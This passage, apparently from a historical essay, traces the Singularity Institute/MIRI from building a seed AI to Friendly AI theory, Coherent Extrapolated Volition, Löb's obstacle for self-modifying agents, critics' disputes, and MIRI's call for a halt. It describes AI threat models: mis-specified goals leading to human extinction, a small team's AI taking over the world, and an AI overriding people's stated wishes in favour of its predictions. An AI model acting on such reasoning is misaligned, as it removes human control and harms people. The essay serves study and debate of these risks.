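2. If some things are right, a superintelligence will probably discover which.
3. If nothing is, a world in which an AI kills everyone is no worse than the present one.
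4. Either way, he should build the superintelligence.

Step 2 is incomplete, because an AI could discover what is right and have no interest in doing it. Step 3 is no better, because people who doubt that morality is a fact about the universe can still strongly prefer to stay alive.

Yudkowsky saw part of the problem before the institute existed. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he wrote that he had made a "huge philosophical blunder" about morality at sixteen and had not admitted there was a problem until he was twenty, which he turned in September 1999. This fits the documents fairly well, since he was already allowing for a disaster that October and started his paper on Friendly AI a year later. But it means he kept planning to build an AI for two or three years after he had recognised the danger, so concern about safety did not stop the project by itself.

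Yudkowsky's account of what finally changed his mind is a recollection, from essays he wrote in September 2008. In *My Naturalistic Awakening*, Yudkowsky (2008) warned that he was unsure of the order of events, "let alone what year", and that people who had been present had already corrected him once. One commenter thought that most of the change had happened about a year earlier than he remembered. Five days after that essay, Yudkowsky gave the date as late 2002.

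He traced the change to a science-fiction story he never finished. Its plot involved a mindless physical effect that forced a certain outcome, and therefore also whatever earlier events were needed to bring it about. Until then he had considered only two things that produce complicated designs, human intelligence and natural selection, and had treated them as opposites. With a third example, he saw that all of them restrict the future to a small part of what is possible. He called anything that does this an "optimization process".

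The idea matters for morality because it removes the person one tends to imagine inside the machine. An AI of this kind needs only three parts:

1. A model that predicts what each possible action would lead to.
2. A "utility function", which gives every outcome a score.
3. A procedure that picks the action with the best predicted score.

Greater intelligence improves the AI's model of the world, but nothing in the design uses the better model to check whether the scores are right. The AI may well learn what people consider good, and even what its programmers meant to ask for, but these are just more facts it can use to get a higher score. Yudkowsky concluded that such a machine would steer the future toward any outcome, given the corresponding utility function.

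An example from the time shows how a small error in the scores could be fatal. Hibbard had proposed that AIs should learn to value human happiness, which they would recognise from facial expressions, voices and body language. On 29 May 2003 Yudkowsky answered that "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins" would satisfy this goal too, and would presumably smile better than people do. The design would seem to work as long as the AI was too weak to replace people with mannequins, or calculated that it would lose the fight. The message shows that he held the new view within about six months of the date he later gave.

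Hibbard's own position was closer to this than the quarrel suggests. *SIAI critique*, his page about the debate, summarises a defence of the institute's guidelines as being about minds that derive their own values, and replies that "values can only be derived from values". Yudkowsky had once counted on an AI being able to reason its way from no values to good ones, which is impossible if Hibbard is right.

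The argument is strong against the belief that intelligence brings goodness with it, but weaker as a prediction about every possible AI. Commenting on *My Naturalistic Awakening*, a reader called Roko pointed out that a mind need not have a fixed utility function, and said he had seen no evidence that self-modifying minds tend to acquire one. He added that having a simple mathematical description was no reason to build such a mind. Yudkowsky agreed that humans do not maximise a utility function and that some problems of Friendly AI are hard to describe in those terms, but he stood by the insight.

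His 2001 design let people correct an error in the goal, but an error in the rules for revising the goal could still persist.

Yudkowsky already understood in 2001 that a badly designed goal could be disastrous. *Creating Friendly AI* describes an AI that fills the universe with copies of its programmer. But he recalled that he had then regarded Friendliness as something to include "just to be sure", because he did not know whether a superintelligence could pursue a pointless goal for ever. After his views changed in 2002, he was certain that it could. He saw that the goal system he had designed in 1997 would have turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run and stores of energy with no use.

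In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky attributed most of his change in policy to feeling. He had carefully argued for accepting the risk of a fundamental mistake, but the possibility had never seemed real to him. He now thought the only safe rule was not to proceed until he knew positively that it was safe. Documents can confirm the change in policy but not what he felt in 2001.

### What the 2004 proposal asks an AI to compute

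If an AI pursues whatever goal it has, somebody has to choose the goal. Yudkowsky proposed a way to choose it in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, which he wrote in May 2004. The institute announced the paper in August under its original title, "Collective Volition".

He began with a man called Fred, who has to choose between two boxes. Fred wants a diamond, thinks it is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his instructions without helping him. Yudkowsky used the word "volition" for the sense in which Fred wants box B. To work out a volition, the AI would start from a detailed model of the person's mind and predict what they would want under four conditions:

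- **If they knew more.** Fred would ask for box B.
- **If they thought faster.** Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might find a much simpler way after another week of thought.
- **If they were more the people they wished to be.** Suppose that Fred wants to kill a man called Steve, and says it is to protect others. In fact he hates Steve, believes that hatred never justifies killing, and hopes to outgrow it. A Fred with less hatred would be horrified by the plan, so the AI should not count it as part of his volition.
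- **If they had grown up further together.** People change one another's minds, so the AI has to predict how they would develop in company, not each one alone.

The AI would do this for all of humanity and act where the results agreed. Because it would not simply count votes, a strong, consistent wish held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%.

Yudkowsky named three things that should make the AI more cautious. "Spread" is unpredictability, when a person's extrapolated wishes could turn out in several ways. "Muddle" is self-contradiction, as when someone would reject a banana if they got one and complain if they did not. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as they are now. All three were to weaken a wish for something to happen much faster than a wish to prevent something. If there were an 80% chance that people's distant future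 selves would attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons nobody can now understand, the AI should not fill people's lives with cheesecake, but it probably should stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. If the calculation became too chaotic, a young AI was to call a programmer or shut itself down.

He intended the result to govern the world only temporarily. He called the calculation an "initial dynamic", whose main job was to find out what people would want in its place. They might want a better version, a different kind of AI, or no AI, in which case the system would shut itself down in an orderly way.

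The case for such an indirect method is clearest in his objection to giving an AI a list of moral rules. Suppose, he wrote, that everything people care about could be added up as

*U*(*x*) = *U*<sub>1</sub>(*x*) + *U*<sub>2</sub>(*x*) + … + *U*<sub>245</sub>(*x*),

where *x* is a possible future and each term is one human drive. The number 245 only stands for "hundreds". Programmers who write ten commandments are trying to copy the first ten terms. Their copies, *V*<sub>1</sub> to *V*<sub>10</sub>, will not match the originals exactly. Even if they did, the AI would be indifferent to the other 235, and would sacrifice any of them for a slight gain in the first ten. It might protect people from every harm, for instance, by taking away their liberty. Extrapolation avoids the need for a list because the AI takes the terms from people's minds. It also allows for moral progress, since people may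 one day look back on some ordinary practice of the present as they now look back on slavery. And it gives the programmers no more say than anyone else.

The obvious worry is that the AI might override what people say they want. Yudkowsky accepted that a refusal should settle the matter between human beings. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, nobody should claim to be following his deeper wishes, because people are bad at predicting one another and too fond of interfering. Yudkowsky thought a superintelligence needed different precautions, since a machine that obeyed Fred's literal wish might kill him. This answer depends entirely on the AI's predictions being good. An AI that relies on its model of Fred over what he says has lost the most direct way to find out that the model is wrong.

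*The Maximally Distributed Intelligence Explosion* (Cortese, 2014) argues that any single agent that decides humanity's fate violates people's wish to determine their own lives, even if it works exactly as intended. Yudkowsky could reply that if people would object to such an arrangement, the AI would discover this and withdraw. But the AI would be relying on predictions of what people would want, while Cortese's objection is about the wishes of actual people.

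Yudkowsky divided Friendly AI into three problems. He thought the easiest was keeping a well-specified goal stable while the AI rewrites itself, which he considered "relatively straightforward" in theory. Choosing something nice for the AI to do was harder. The hardest was specifying any goal at all in a way that did not "automatically wipe out the human species". He gave the example of an AI trained to make people smile, which might cover the solar system with tiny smiley faces.

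The proposal still made the project considerably harder. In 2001 his working model had been an AI that respected people's wishes and tried to fulfil their requests. Now the AI had to predict what billions of people would want if they had spent years learning and arguing. He wrote that nobody could program this directly and only a generally intelligent AI could learn to do it. The programmers would therefore have to build a powerful AI before they could find out in detail what its goal implied, and keep it safe in the meantime.

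"Coherent Extrapolated Volition" did not require the programmers to define volition perfectly, because a good enough first version could help to find a better one. But they had to know what counted as good enough, and the proposal offered no test. Yudkowsky called his own concepts of spread, muddle and distance "ad hoc". He acknowledged that some of the remaining problems might be "impossible or ill-defined", and that he might scrap the whole idea in 2005. Parts of the essay were out of date two days after he wrote them. He had confused the rules for a starting procedure with the rules for a pleasant world to live in, and he left the mistake in the text to show that he was still working it out.

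### Money, programmers, design and risk

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* appeared about eighteen months after the change Yudkowsky remembered, so it cannot have caused that change. There are four other possible explanations: the institute had no money or programmers, he had turned to teaching rationality, he had lost faith in his design, or he had come to see the risk differently.

Lack of money fits the dates well. The Atkinses withdrew their support in November 2002, the same season Yudkowsky says he decided to stop. The institute remained poor afterwards. Emerson listed about $9,000 in donations for March and April 2004, of which Edwin Evans had given $7,000. He was also looking for donors who would match up to $10,000 in gifts towards a "subsistence salary" for Yudkowsky. The institute was struggling to pay one researcher, so it could not have hired a team, whatever it thought about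 safety.

But money was probably not the only obstacle in 2004. The institute had never been able to afford a team, and until 2002 Yudkowsky had still planned to start as soon as it could. In 2004 Emerson asked for money for theory rather than for enough to begin programming, and wrote that the theory had to be sufficiently complete before the project could "responsibly begin". Yudkowsky's seed AI project also did not start when the institute's finances later improved. Timelines records that the investor Peter Thiel matched $100,000 in donations in a drive that ended in February 2006.

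A lack of money may still have made the decision easier, since theory needed only one salary and building an AI needed many. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), Yudkowsky argued that blaming the lack of funds would have been more comfortable. A researcher who says "I'm ready to write code, just give me the funding" gets some credit, he wrote, while one who admits to not being ready loses status at once. This makes his admission somewhat more believable. But he exaggerated how unusual his position was. Goertzel replied in the comments that trying to understand AI before building it has a well-known name, "theoretical AI research", and that a fair share of academics in the field do it.

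The institute was partly responsible for its shortage of programmers. Staff later said that more than one brilliant person had not got in touch for fear of not being good enough, and the high standards on the recruitment page gave such people good reason for that fear. Those standards make sense if a single mistake might kill everyone, since a merely competent programmer would then be worse than none. If that was the reason for them, the unfilled positions were largely a result of the institute's new view of the risk. The institute might have struggled to recruit anyway, as it could offer very little pay.

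The turn to rationality came too late to have caused the change. The first sign of it is a book that Yudkowsky proposed in April 2003, about half a year later, as a way to find programmers for the AI. He published an introduction to Bayesian reasoning that year and *A Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation* in January 2005, and teaching people to think clearly eventually became a large part of his work.

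It is harder to say whether Yudkowsky had lost faith in the design. Emerson wrote in May 2004 that the framework for the AI was "close to completion" and that it was a much more sophisticated descendant of *Levels of Organization*. On this account, only the theory of Friendliness was missing. But in the same month Yudkowsky listed "the technical problems of AI" among the things his group still had to solve. He complained that everything he had tried to write in the previous three years was out of date by the time he published it, which would include *Levels of Organization*. Yudkowsky is the better witness, since he was responsible for the design, while Emerson had been in his job for ten weeks and was writing to donors.

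Yudkowsky's later recollections also show that he came to doubt the design. After the draft of *Levels of Organization* appeared in 2002, a reader named Emil Gilliam asked whether the AI was too much like a human mind. Yudkowsky replied that people would probably find a completely alien design too difficult to build. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* he called this reply an excuse. He wrote that someone who understands flight can build a machine without feathers, and that he had stayed close to the human mind because he did not understand intelligence well enough to depart from it. But there is no dated statement from 2002 or 2003 in which he gives this doubt as a reason for waiting, so he may have noticed the weakness only when he looked back.

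The new view of the risk is the best-supported explanation. It appears in his letters of May 2003 and in the institute's policy a year later, and it explains why the institute required a finished theory before starting, which lack of money cannot. The evidence is weakest for the beginning. No announcement of the decision from late 2002 seems to survive, and in his messages of that November and December he discussed funding and strategy without mentioning it. Almost everything known about his reasons comes from him. The 2004 bulletin mentions Michael Wilson, who also worked with the institute in these years, only as the donor of $200.

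## From building to research, and the dispute over the plan

The Singularity Institute went on planning to build an AI for about ten years after Yudkowsky concluded that he was not ready to start. The plan changed in small steps, which are easiest to follow on the institute's tax forms, where an American charity has to state its main purpose. Timelines collects the wording:

| First used | Stated purpose | Place of building an AI |
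|---|---|---|
| 2000 | "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence" | The whole purpose |
| 2007 | "To develop safe, stable and self-modifying Artificial General Intelligence", and to foster a community of researchers | Still first |
| 2010 | "To develop the theory and particulars of safe self-improving Artificial Intelligence", to support other researchers, and to improve humanity's chances of surviving new technology | Implied at most |
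| 2013 | "To ensure that the creation of smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive impact", through research, publicity and advice | Last, and only "as necessary" |

In the first two versions of its stated purpose, the institute committed to building an AI, but in the third to producing a theory, without making clear who would use it. In 2013 it removed the idea of self-improvement, and from then on the stated purpose covered any AI more intelligent than people, whoever built it and however it worked.

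The words "as necessary" were a compromise, as Luke Muehlhauser, who had become executive director in November 2011, explained in *Friendly AI Research as Effective Altruism* (2013). Yudkowsky usually talked about the institute, or an equivalent, creating Friendly AI. Muehlhauser hoped this would never be necessary but did not want to rule it out.

A line on a tax form is weak evidence of what people intend, but Yudkowsky said much the same in a 2011 interview with the mathematician John Baez. Baez asked about his goals, since Yudkowsky seemed to be spending his time on a blog about rationality. Yudkowsky said he still thought self-improving AI was the best way to protect humanity's future, but after some years of failing to interest other people in it, he had decided he first needed to teach them the basics. He planned to write a book on rationality, study mathematics for at least a year,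 work out how a self-modifying AI should make decisions, and then write the program and run it.

By October 2013 Yudkowsky was less particular about who ran the project. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014) is a transcript of a meeting between Yudkowsky, Muehlhauser and three sceptical visitors: Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and the AI researchers Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei. Yudkowsky said that civilisation did not seem to be handling the problem of Friendliness, so the mission was to "just go do it". The AI did not have to come out of "MIRI's basement", but it had to come from a project that had, from the beginning, taken the danger far more seriously than any existing one. He had little hope of approaching another team thirty years later with results that would make its AI safe.

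The institute moved from Atlanta to the San Francisco Bay Area in February 2005. Thiel joined its board of advisers a year later, and he and his foundation remained important donors until 2015. By its own account (MIRI, 2024), the institute mainly tried to build communities of people interested in clear thinking and in threats to humanity's survival from about 2006 to 2012. It ran an annual conference, the Singularity Summit, which it sold at the end of 2012. In April 2013 Muehlhauser announced that the institute would cut back on outreach and concentrate on the mathematics of Friendly AI.

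He gave his reasons at the October meeting. Nobody else was likely to make the technical progress, and he thought some questions of strategy could be answered only by people trying to design a safe system. Technical problems also attracted cleverer people and more attention from academics than strategy did. Other groups had taken over the teaching and community work.

### Whether a self-rewriting AI keeps its goals

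The mathematics concerned whether a program that repeatedly rewrites itself would keep its original goals, a question left over from the seed AI. In 2004 Yudkowsky had thought this the easiest of his three problems and "relatively straightforward" in theory, but in 2011 he told Baez that he did not know how to solve it.

He argued informally that an AI's goals should be stable. If Gandhi were offered a pill that would make him want to kill people, he would refuse it, because he does not want people to die. An AI that judges every change by its present goals should likewise refuse any change that would damage them. But to do so, it has to predict how its altered self will behave, and that self may be more intelligent than it is.

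The German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had published the most exact proposal for such a program in 2003. He called it a Gödel machine, after the logician Kurt Gödel, and a later version of the paper appeared in the same 2007 book as Yudkowsky's *Levels of Organization*. The machine works like this:

1. Its programmers give it axioms that describe its hardware, its own starting code and what they know about its surroundings. They also give it a utility function, such as the total reward it will collect in its lifetime.
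2. One part of the program works on the task in hand. Another part, the proof searcher, works through possible proofs.
3. The searcher looks for a proof that a particular rewrite is worth making at once.
4. If it finds one, the machine makes the rewrite, which may replace any of its code, including the proof searcher.

In simplified notation, with *U* for utility and *E* for its expected value, the machine has to prove that

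*E*(*U* if it rewrites now) > *E*(*U* if it keeps searching).

The test is demanding because the right-hand side includes the better rewrites the machine could find if it kept searching. Suppose the present program would earn 100 and a proposed rewrite would earn 103. The rewrite still fails the test if searching a little longer would lead to a different rewrite and a total of 110. Schmidhuber could therefore show that any rewrite the machine makes is the best choice available to it, given its axioms and its utility function.

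EURISKO had edited its own control loop and introduced bugs every time. A Gödel machine would make no such mistakes if its axioms were true, but it would also do very little. It has to ignore any improvement it cannot prove, and Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent system of axioms rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. A long search for proofs could also take more time than the rewrites would save. Outside a simple simulated world, nobody knows how to write axioms that would let the machine prove anything useful about the future. No one seems to have built a full working version.

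Yudkowsky worked on a further difficulty with Marcello Herreshoff, a Stanford student who, he told Baez, had once proved in thirty seconds something that he himself had failed to prove in an hour. Their paper, *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), concerns an agent that takes an action only after proving that it will achieve the goal. The agent wants to build a successor that follows the same rule, using the same axioms. One would expect it to approve of a successor so much like itself, but the obvious way of justifying this breaks down:

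1. The parent cannot check the successor's actions one by one, since the successor will meet situations that the parent has not foreseen.
2. It does know that the successor will act only after proving that the action achieves the goal.
3. To conclude that the action really will achieve the goal, the parent needs a general rule: whatever these axioms prove is true.
4. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 rules this out. If a system of axioms can prove "if I can prove *P*, then *P* is true", it can already prove *P*.
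5. A parent with the general rule could therefore prove every statement, including 1 = 2. If its axioms are consistent, it cannot have the rule, and it cannot approve the successor on these grounds.

Löb's theorem follows quickly from another of Gödel's results, that a consistent system of this kind can never prove its own consistency. Suppose such a system, *T*, proves "if *T* proves *P*, then *P* is true". Then *T* also proves the equivalent statement "if *P* is false, then *T* does not prove *P*". Now make a second system by adding to *T* the assumption that *P* is false. The second system can prove that *T* does not prove *P*. But the added assumption could cause a contradiction only if *T* did prove *P*, so the second system can prove its own consistency. By Gödel's result, it must be inconsistent. The added assumption therefore does cause a contradiction, which means that *T* proves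 *P*.

A parent can still trust a successor that is weaker than itself. If the parent has the axioms of *T* and one more, "whatever *T* proves is true", it can approve a successor that uses *T* alone. With a hundred such axioms stacked up, it could have a hundred generations of descendants, each able to prove a little less than the one before, whereas a seed AI is supposed to build successors more capable than itself. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found technical ways to avoid the decline, but wrote that these only partly dealt with the underlying puzzle. They had no satisfactory rule for agents that work with probabilities instead of proofs.

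Simply letting the agent trust its successors also fails, as Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares showed in *Problems of Self-Reference in Self-Improving Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (2014). Suppose an agent has to press a button at some point, no matter when. Today it reasons that tomorrow's version will act only in ways that get the button pressed, so it need not press the button today. Tomorrow's version reasons the same way, so no version ever presses the button.

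A Gödel machine probably also runs into Löb's obstacle whenever a proposed rewrite includes a new proof searcher whose later decisions it cannot trace. It could still accept a change it can trace completely, such as a faster routine that always gives the same answers as the old one.

The theorem is beyond dispute, but its relevance to real AI is less clear because hardly any system acts only on proofs. Steinhardt raised this at the 2013 meeting, saying that Yudkowsky seemed to want a theorem-prover in place of statistical testing. Yudkowsky answered that he would gladly accept a statistical guarantee of 99.999%, but did not believe that testing could get anyone even to 90%. After a thousand draws from a barrel without a failure, the next draw from that barrel is very probably safe too, but an AI that has become superintelligent is no longer drawing from the same barrel. An error in an AI's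 rewrite of itself can also change the purpose of every later version, whereas an ordinary program is still the same program after it makes an error.

Amodei asked whether a Friendly AI could include a vision system that had learned from examples and whose inner workings nobody understood. Yudkowsky had no objection to ordinary statistical learning, as long as it supplied beliefs about the world and did not control how the AI changed itself. He was much more nervous about a mix of programs that rewrote one another, though the only real example he could think of was EURISKO. Steinhardt doubted that designers had to build safety in from the start. He thought that the more technical work people did on safety, the later in a system's development they could add it. Developers of large AI systems have mostly done what Steinhardt described, training a network first and working on its behaviour afterwards.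 MIRI's mathematics has played little part in their work, but this does not settle whether their approach is safe.

### Goertzel and Karnofsky

The institute's critics disagreed with one another about what was wrong with the plan. Goertzel was its director of research from 2007 to 2010, though he worked only on OpenCog there. In October 2010, after stepping down, he criticized the institute's "Scary Idea", the claim that anyone who builds an advanced AI without a worked-out theory of Friendliness will very likely cause the end of humanity. He could not find the full argument written down, so he reconstructed it. In his version, a mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not care about people. Human values are also fragile, so an AI that had them only roughly right might still do something terrible, and it might become superhuman too quickly for anyone to correct it.

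Goertzel replied that people would design an AI, teach it and raise it among themselves, not pick a mind at random. He thought human values were fuzzier and more robust than the institute supposed, and he did not expect a system with the abilities of a child to become superhuman overnight. He thought any good theory of AI ethics would come from experiments with early systems.

His complaint about the missing argument was fair, since the institute's case was scattered over hundreds of Yudkowsky's blog posts. His answer to the point about random minds is weaker. A designer who aims for something good and narrowly misses has not picked a mind at random either, and Yudkowsky's example of tiny smiling mannequins describes such a miss.

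Karnofsky published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* in May 2012 to explain why GiveWell would not recommend the institute to donors. Goertzel thought the institute was too frightened of AI, whereas Karnofsky thought its own remedy was dangerous. He argued that any AI designed to maximise a "Friendly" utility function would be extremely risky, however carefully its makers had checked their theory, because they would have been unable to test the theory and a single mistake could be fatal.

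He proposed building AI as a tool. Google Maps, for example, works out the best route and shows it to the driver, but does not drive the car. A very powerful AI could likewise compute what would happen under different plans and leave people to choose. He thought the institute had overlooked the distinction between tools and agents, and that its scenario depended on many separate assumptions all being true. He also doubted that the institute was up to its task. It had few impressive endorsements and little to show for its work, and two former employees had stolen about $118,000 from it.

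Yudkowsky replied in June, in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*. He pointed out that building tools had not been an obvious solution to Good, Minsky or any of the other well-known people who had thought about the danger, so it was odd to blame the institute for neglecting it. His main argument was that Google Maps is safe because its question is narrow. The program needs only a measure of travel time, and a driver can see whether the route makes sense. If someone asks a superhuman machine for a plan to cure cancer, the machine has to search an enormous number of plans and decide which to display, so it needs some standard of what is good. The people reading the plan may be unable to tell what it would do.

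This is a strong reply to the claim that tools avoid the problem of values. It is a weaker defense of the institute's own plan, because a tool that displays a bad plan at least gives people a chance to reject it. Developers have since turned many tools into agents, because customers want the work done and not just described.

Muehlhauser answered the rest in July, accepting much of the criticism of the organisation and describing what it was doing to improve. According to Timelines, the institute had by then won court judgments for the full sum against both thieves and recovered several thousand dollars. Yudkowsky wrote that Karnofsky's post had "a warm place in my heart" because it was only the second attempt at informed criticism, the first being the debate with Hanson. Open Philanthropy, the grant-making group that grew out of GiveWell, gave MIRI $500,000 in 2016 despite "strong reservations"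 about the research it had reviewed. In 2020 it gave MIRI $7.7 million over two years.

### Wei Dai and the race to build first

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early proposal for digital money, has made a different objection for more than twenty years. In 2004 he suggested that the institute might do more good by drawing attention to the dangers of unsafe AI, and by studying how to increase human intelligence once the technology allowed it. In late 2025 he reopened the argument on LessWrong, criticizing the plan, as it stood around 2013, that MIRI or a similar small team would build a Friendly AI powerful enough to change the world.

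Defenders of that plan usually say it was worth trying because nobody yet knew how hard alignment would be. Dai replied that the plan would have been bad even if alignment had turned out to be easy. The team would have had to settle questions about the nature of morality that philosophers have argued over for centuries, and it would have relied heavily on Yudkowsky's answers. Dai had once asked him how anyone would catch his mistakes if he was the only philosopher on the team. Some dangers might also have been too obscure for a few people to notice. The people in charge would have gained enormous power and exposed the whole world to a risk that most people had not accepted.

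One commenter, arguing partly as devil's advocate, agreed that all this was bad but thought it unavoidable. Somebody would eventually build a superintelligence, and that team would have the same problems and probably care less about them. The commenter also doubted that increasing human intelligence would help, since most existing geniuses do not work on making AI safe, and more of them might speed everything up.

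Another commenter took the plan to be conditional. The team would try to solve the problem, and if it failed, it would not build the AI. If it found a solution, checked it many times and settled in some decent way who would control the AI, it might be right to go ahead.

Dai replied with an example from cryptography. Researchers have published proofs that an encryption method is secure, and others have broken it years later because the proof rested on a wrong assumption about what an attacker could do. This happens even though thousands of people in the field look for such errors in public and have good reason to announce them. A small team working fast and in secret would have no outsiders looking for its errors, and Dai did not trust the team to find them itself, however many times it checked.

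This seems the best of Dai's arguments, because it does not depend on the team being foolish or dishonest. MIRI's later conduct also supports him on secrecy, since from November 2018 it kept most of its new research private by default. The "conditional" defence fits what Yudkowsky wrote in 2008, that he would not proceed until he knew it was safe. But a team can only act on its own belief that it has succeeded, and Dai argues that this belief could be wrong.

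His alternative is harder to judge. In 2004 hardly anyone outside a few mailing lists took superhuman AI seriously, so a campaign about its dangers might have reached nobody. When MIRI appealed to the general public and politicians in 2023, it found them more receptive than it had expected. But millions of people had used ChatGPT by then, so this is only slight evidence that an earlier campaign would have worked.

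People also disagreed about how to describe the plan. Dai first called it a plan to build an AI "to take over the world", then toned this down after others objected. The phrase only partly fit the 2004 proposal. The AI would have acted on behalf of all humanity and could have decided to switch itself off, but nobody would have asked humanity first.

### DeepMind

Dai also blamed the institute for helping to start the race it feared. His example was DeepMind, the London company that Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded in 2010 to build general AI. According to an article Dai cited, Legg learned of the idea from a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000, and the company got started after Yudkowsky introduced its founders to Thiel.

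The story about the talk probably gives Yudkowsky too much credit. Legg was working for Goertzel's company, Webmind, at about that time, so he would almost certainly have come across the idea anyway, though the talk may have made him think harder about its implications.

The connection with Thiel is much better supported. Hassabis and Legg attended the institute's Singularity Summit in San Francisco in August 2010. According to the journalist Cade Metz's *Genius Makers* (2021), they met Thiel at a party at his house, where Hassabis got his attention by talking about chess. Thiel became one of DeepMind's first investors, as did Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who named the institute as a main source of his views on the danger of AI. Both men belonged to the institute's small circle of donors at a time when few investors would pay for research on general AI.

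Others have made the charge more broadly. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote on Twitter in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up general AI. He cited the funding of DeepMind and the decision to start OpenAI. Yudkowsky had criticized Altman, who may have enjoyed saying this, but Altman was also in a position to know why he had helped found OpenAI. Torres (2026), in *The Media Is Failing Us*, complained that few journalists know that a wider group of futurist movements helped launch the race to superintelligence. Torres belonged to that group for ten years before turning against it.

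Dai's first commenter usefully separated the institute's plan to build an AI from its efforts to tell people how important AI would be, since it could have done either without the other. The plan probably didn't lead anyone else to build AI sooner. Hassabis is unlikely to have founded DeepMind because he feared MIRI would build AI first, and the company's early systems, neural networks that learned to play video games from the score, took nothing from domdules, Flare or the codic cortex. But the institute's publicity and introductions did help DeepMind. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and OpenAI's founders set up their own company partly so that Google would not control the technology alone.

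So the group very likely did bring forward the founding of at least one major AI company, but how much this sped up AI as a whole is much less certain. The result that persuaded the industry to invest in neural networks came in 2012 from Geoffrey Hinton's group at the University of Toronto, which had no connection with the institute. Its program was far better than its rivals at recognising photographs. The same publicity also brought people and money into alignment research, and nobody has found a way to measure the net effect.

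### From research to a call for a halt

After 2013, MIRI gradually gave up its aim of building AI. MIRI (2017) still described its mission as making sure that smarter-than-human AI has a positive impact. In the accompanying strategy, it hoped that some suitably careful project would build a limited AI with only the abilities needed to end the period of greatest danger. That year it also began a new research programme that involved more engineering. By December 2020, Soares, then its executive director, judged that the programme had "largely failed", and neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to continue.

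In 2023 MIRI made an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI its first priority. Its second was to explain the danger to a wide audience, and its third was research. MIRI said it had changed its priorities because it had lost hope that anyone would find a technical solution in time, and because the public had reacted better than expected to Yudkowsky's warnings. Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI researcher, disagreed in a footnote. She thought that MIRI's advantage lay in research, and that technical arguments aimed at government advisers and AI companies would achieve more than philosophical ones aimed at the public.

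MIRI's mission statement changed again to match. At the end of 2024, MIRI (2024) described its purpose as addressing "the most serious hazards" of smarter-than-human AI. A year later, MIRI (2025) described its purpose as helping humanity make "smart and sober decisions" about it. Neither version gives MIRI a role in building such AI. MIRI expected to spend about $7.1 million in 2025. It now has a communications team and a governance team, and it still supports a small amount of alignment research.

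MIRI's recent accounts of its beginnings conflict. In January 2024 MIRI wrote that its founders had wanted to reach smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence brings greater morality, and that it turned to alignment around 2003. MIRI's history page also gives the original goal as "accelerating progress". But in its December 2025 appeal to donors, MIRI said that its main focus from 2000 to about 2022 had been technical research on building smarter-than-human AI without catastrophe. That is hard to reconcile with the documents for 2000 and 2001, when the institute was trying to get a seed AI built and Friendliness was one part of the design.

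The 2024 version is much closer to the record, though slightly oversimplified. Yudkowsky had already allowed for the possibility of a disaster before the institute existed, so he was not simply relying on a superintelligence to be good. In 2026 MIRI introduced a policy statement by saying it had been warning of extinction "for over two decades". That is fair if one counts from the 2004 policy, or even the 2001 guidelines, but for much of that time MIRI also intended to build the kind of AI it was warning about.

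MIRI now holds that the only reasonable response is to stop developing AI "altogether", in the words of its own page, until someone has solved the alignment problem. Its governance team has drafted an international agreement for this purpose, and in November 2026 it launched an advertising campaign aimed at the public. rcc (2026) welcomed the effort in *rcc's Shortform*, a note on LessWrong, but objected that the campaign's film never explains what superintelligence is or why it would kill anyone.

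MIRI does not want the halt to be permanent, and wrote in 2024 that it would be "an enormous tragedy" if humanity never developed superintelligence. Soares and Yudkowsky did not think that people today should try to align one. They preferred that researchers first find ways to make humans more intelligent, as Dai had suggested in 2004, and leave the problem to those smarter humans.

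## How the seed-AI claims compare with later systems

While MIRI was giving up its aim of building an AI, much richer organisations built systems that write software, prove theorems and help to develop their own successors. These systems make it possible to test five claims Yudkowsky made between 1998 and 2002. He was wrong that people would have to design intelligence by hand, that it would need little computing power, and that a small team could build it by about 2010. He was right that AI would be good at source code, though mostly not for the reasons he gave. He was also right that self-improvement does little for a program that is not already capable.

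### Designing the parts by hand

In the 1999 plan, Yudkowsky wrote that building a seed AI would take a great deal of original design, rather than "a few simple reductive principles and a lot of hardware". In *Levels of Organization*, he wrote that enthusiasts who said early neural networks shared the human brain's parallel architecture should have claimed, at most, that the networks shared an earthworm's. He accepted that a network could learn many kinds of problem with enough computing power, but he thought this made it a useful tool and not a mind.

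Modern AI is much closer to the recipe he rejected. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explains that today's methods mostly harness the intelligence produced by one fairly simple process: training a program to predict a very large body of data. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, describes a model that is given "I really like" and assigns a probability to "chocolate" as the next word. Training adjusts the numbers in the network so that the words that actually come next get higher probabilities. Developers don't program in a sense for billiard balls or teach the concept of five with pegs and holes.

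People still design other parts of the system. According to Raschka, this first stage, pretraining, supplies the knowledge, further training lets the model access it, and the surrounding software, or "harness", lets the model apply it. The later stages can matter more than the first. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that pretraining scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from elsewhere.

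This supports Yudkowsky's claim only slightly. The further training is also a form of learning, and developers use much the same stages for law, chemistry and programming. A trained network may contain many specialised parts, as he thought a mind must, but the training produced them, and the network's developers often cannot say what those parts do.

### Little computing power

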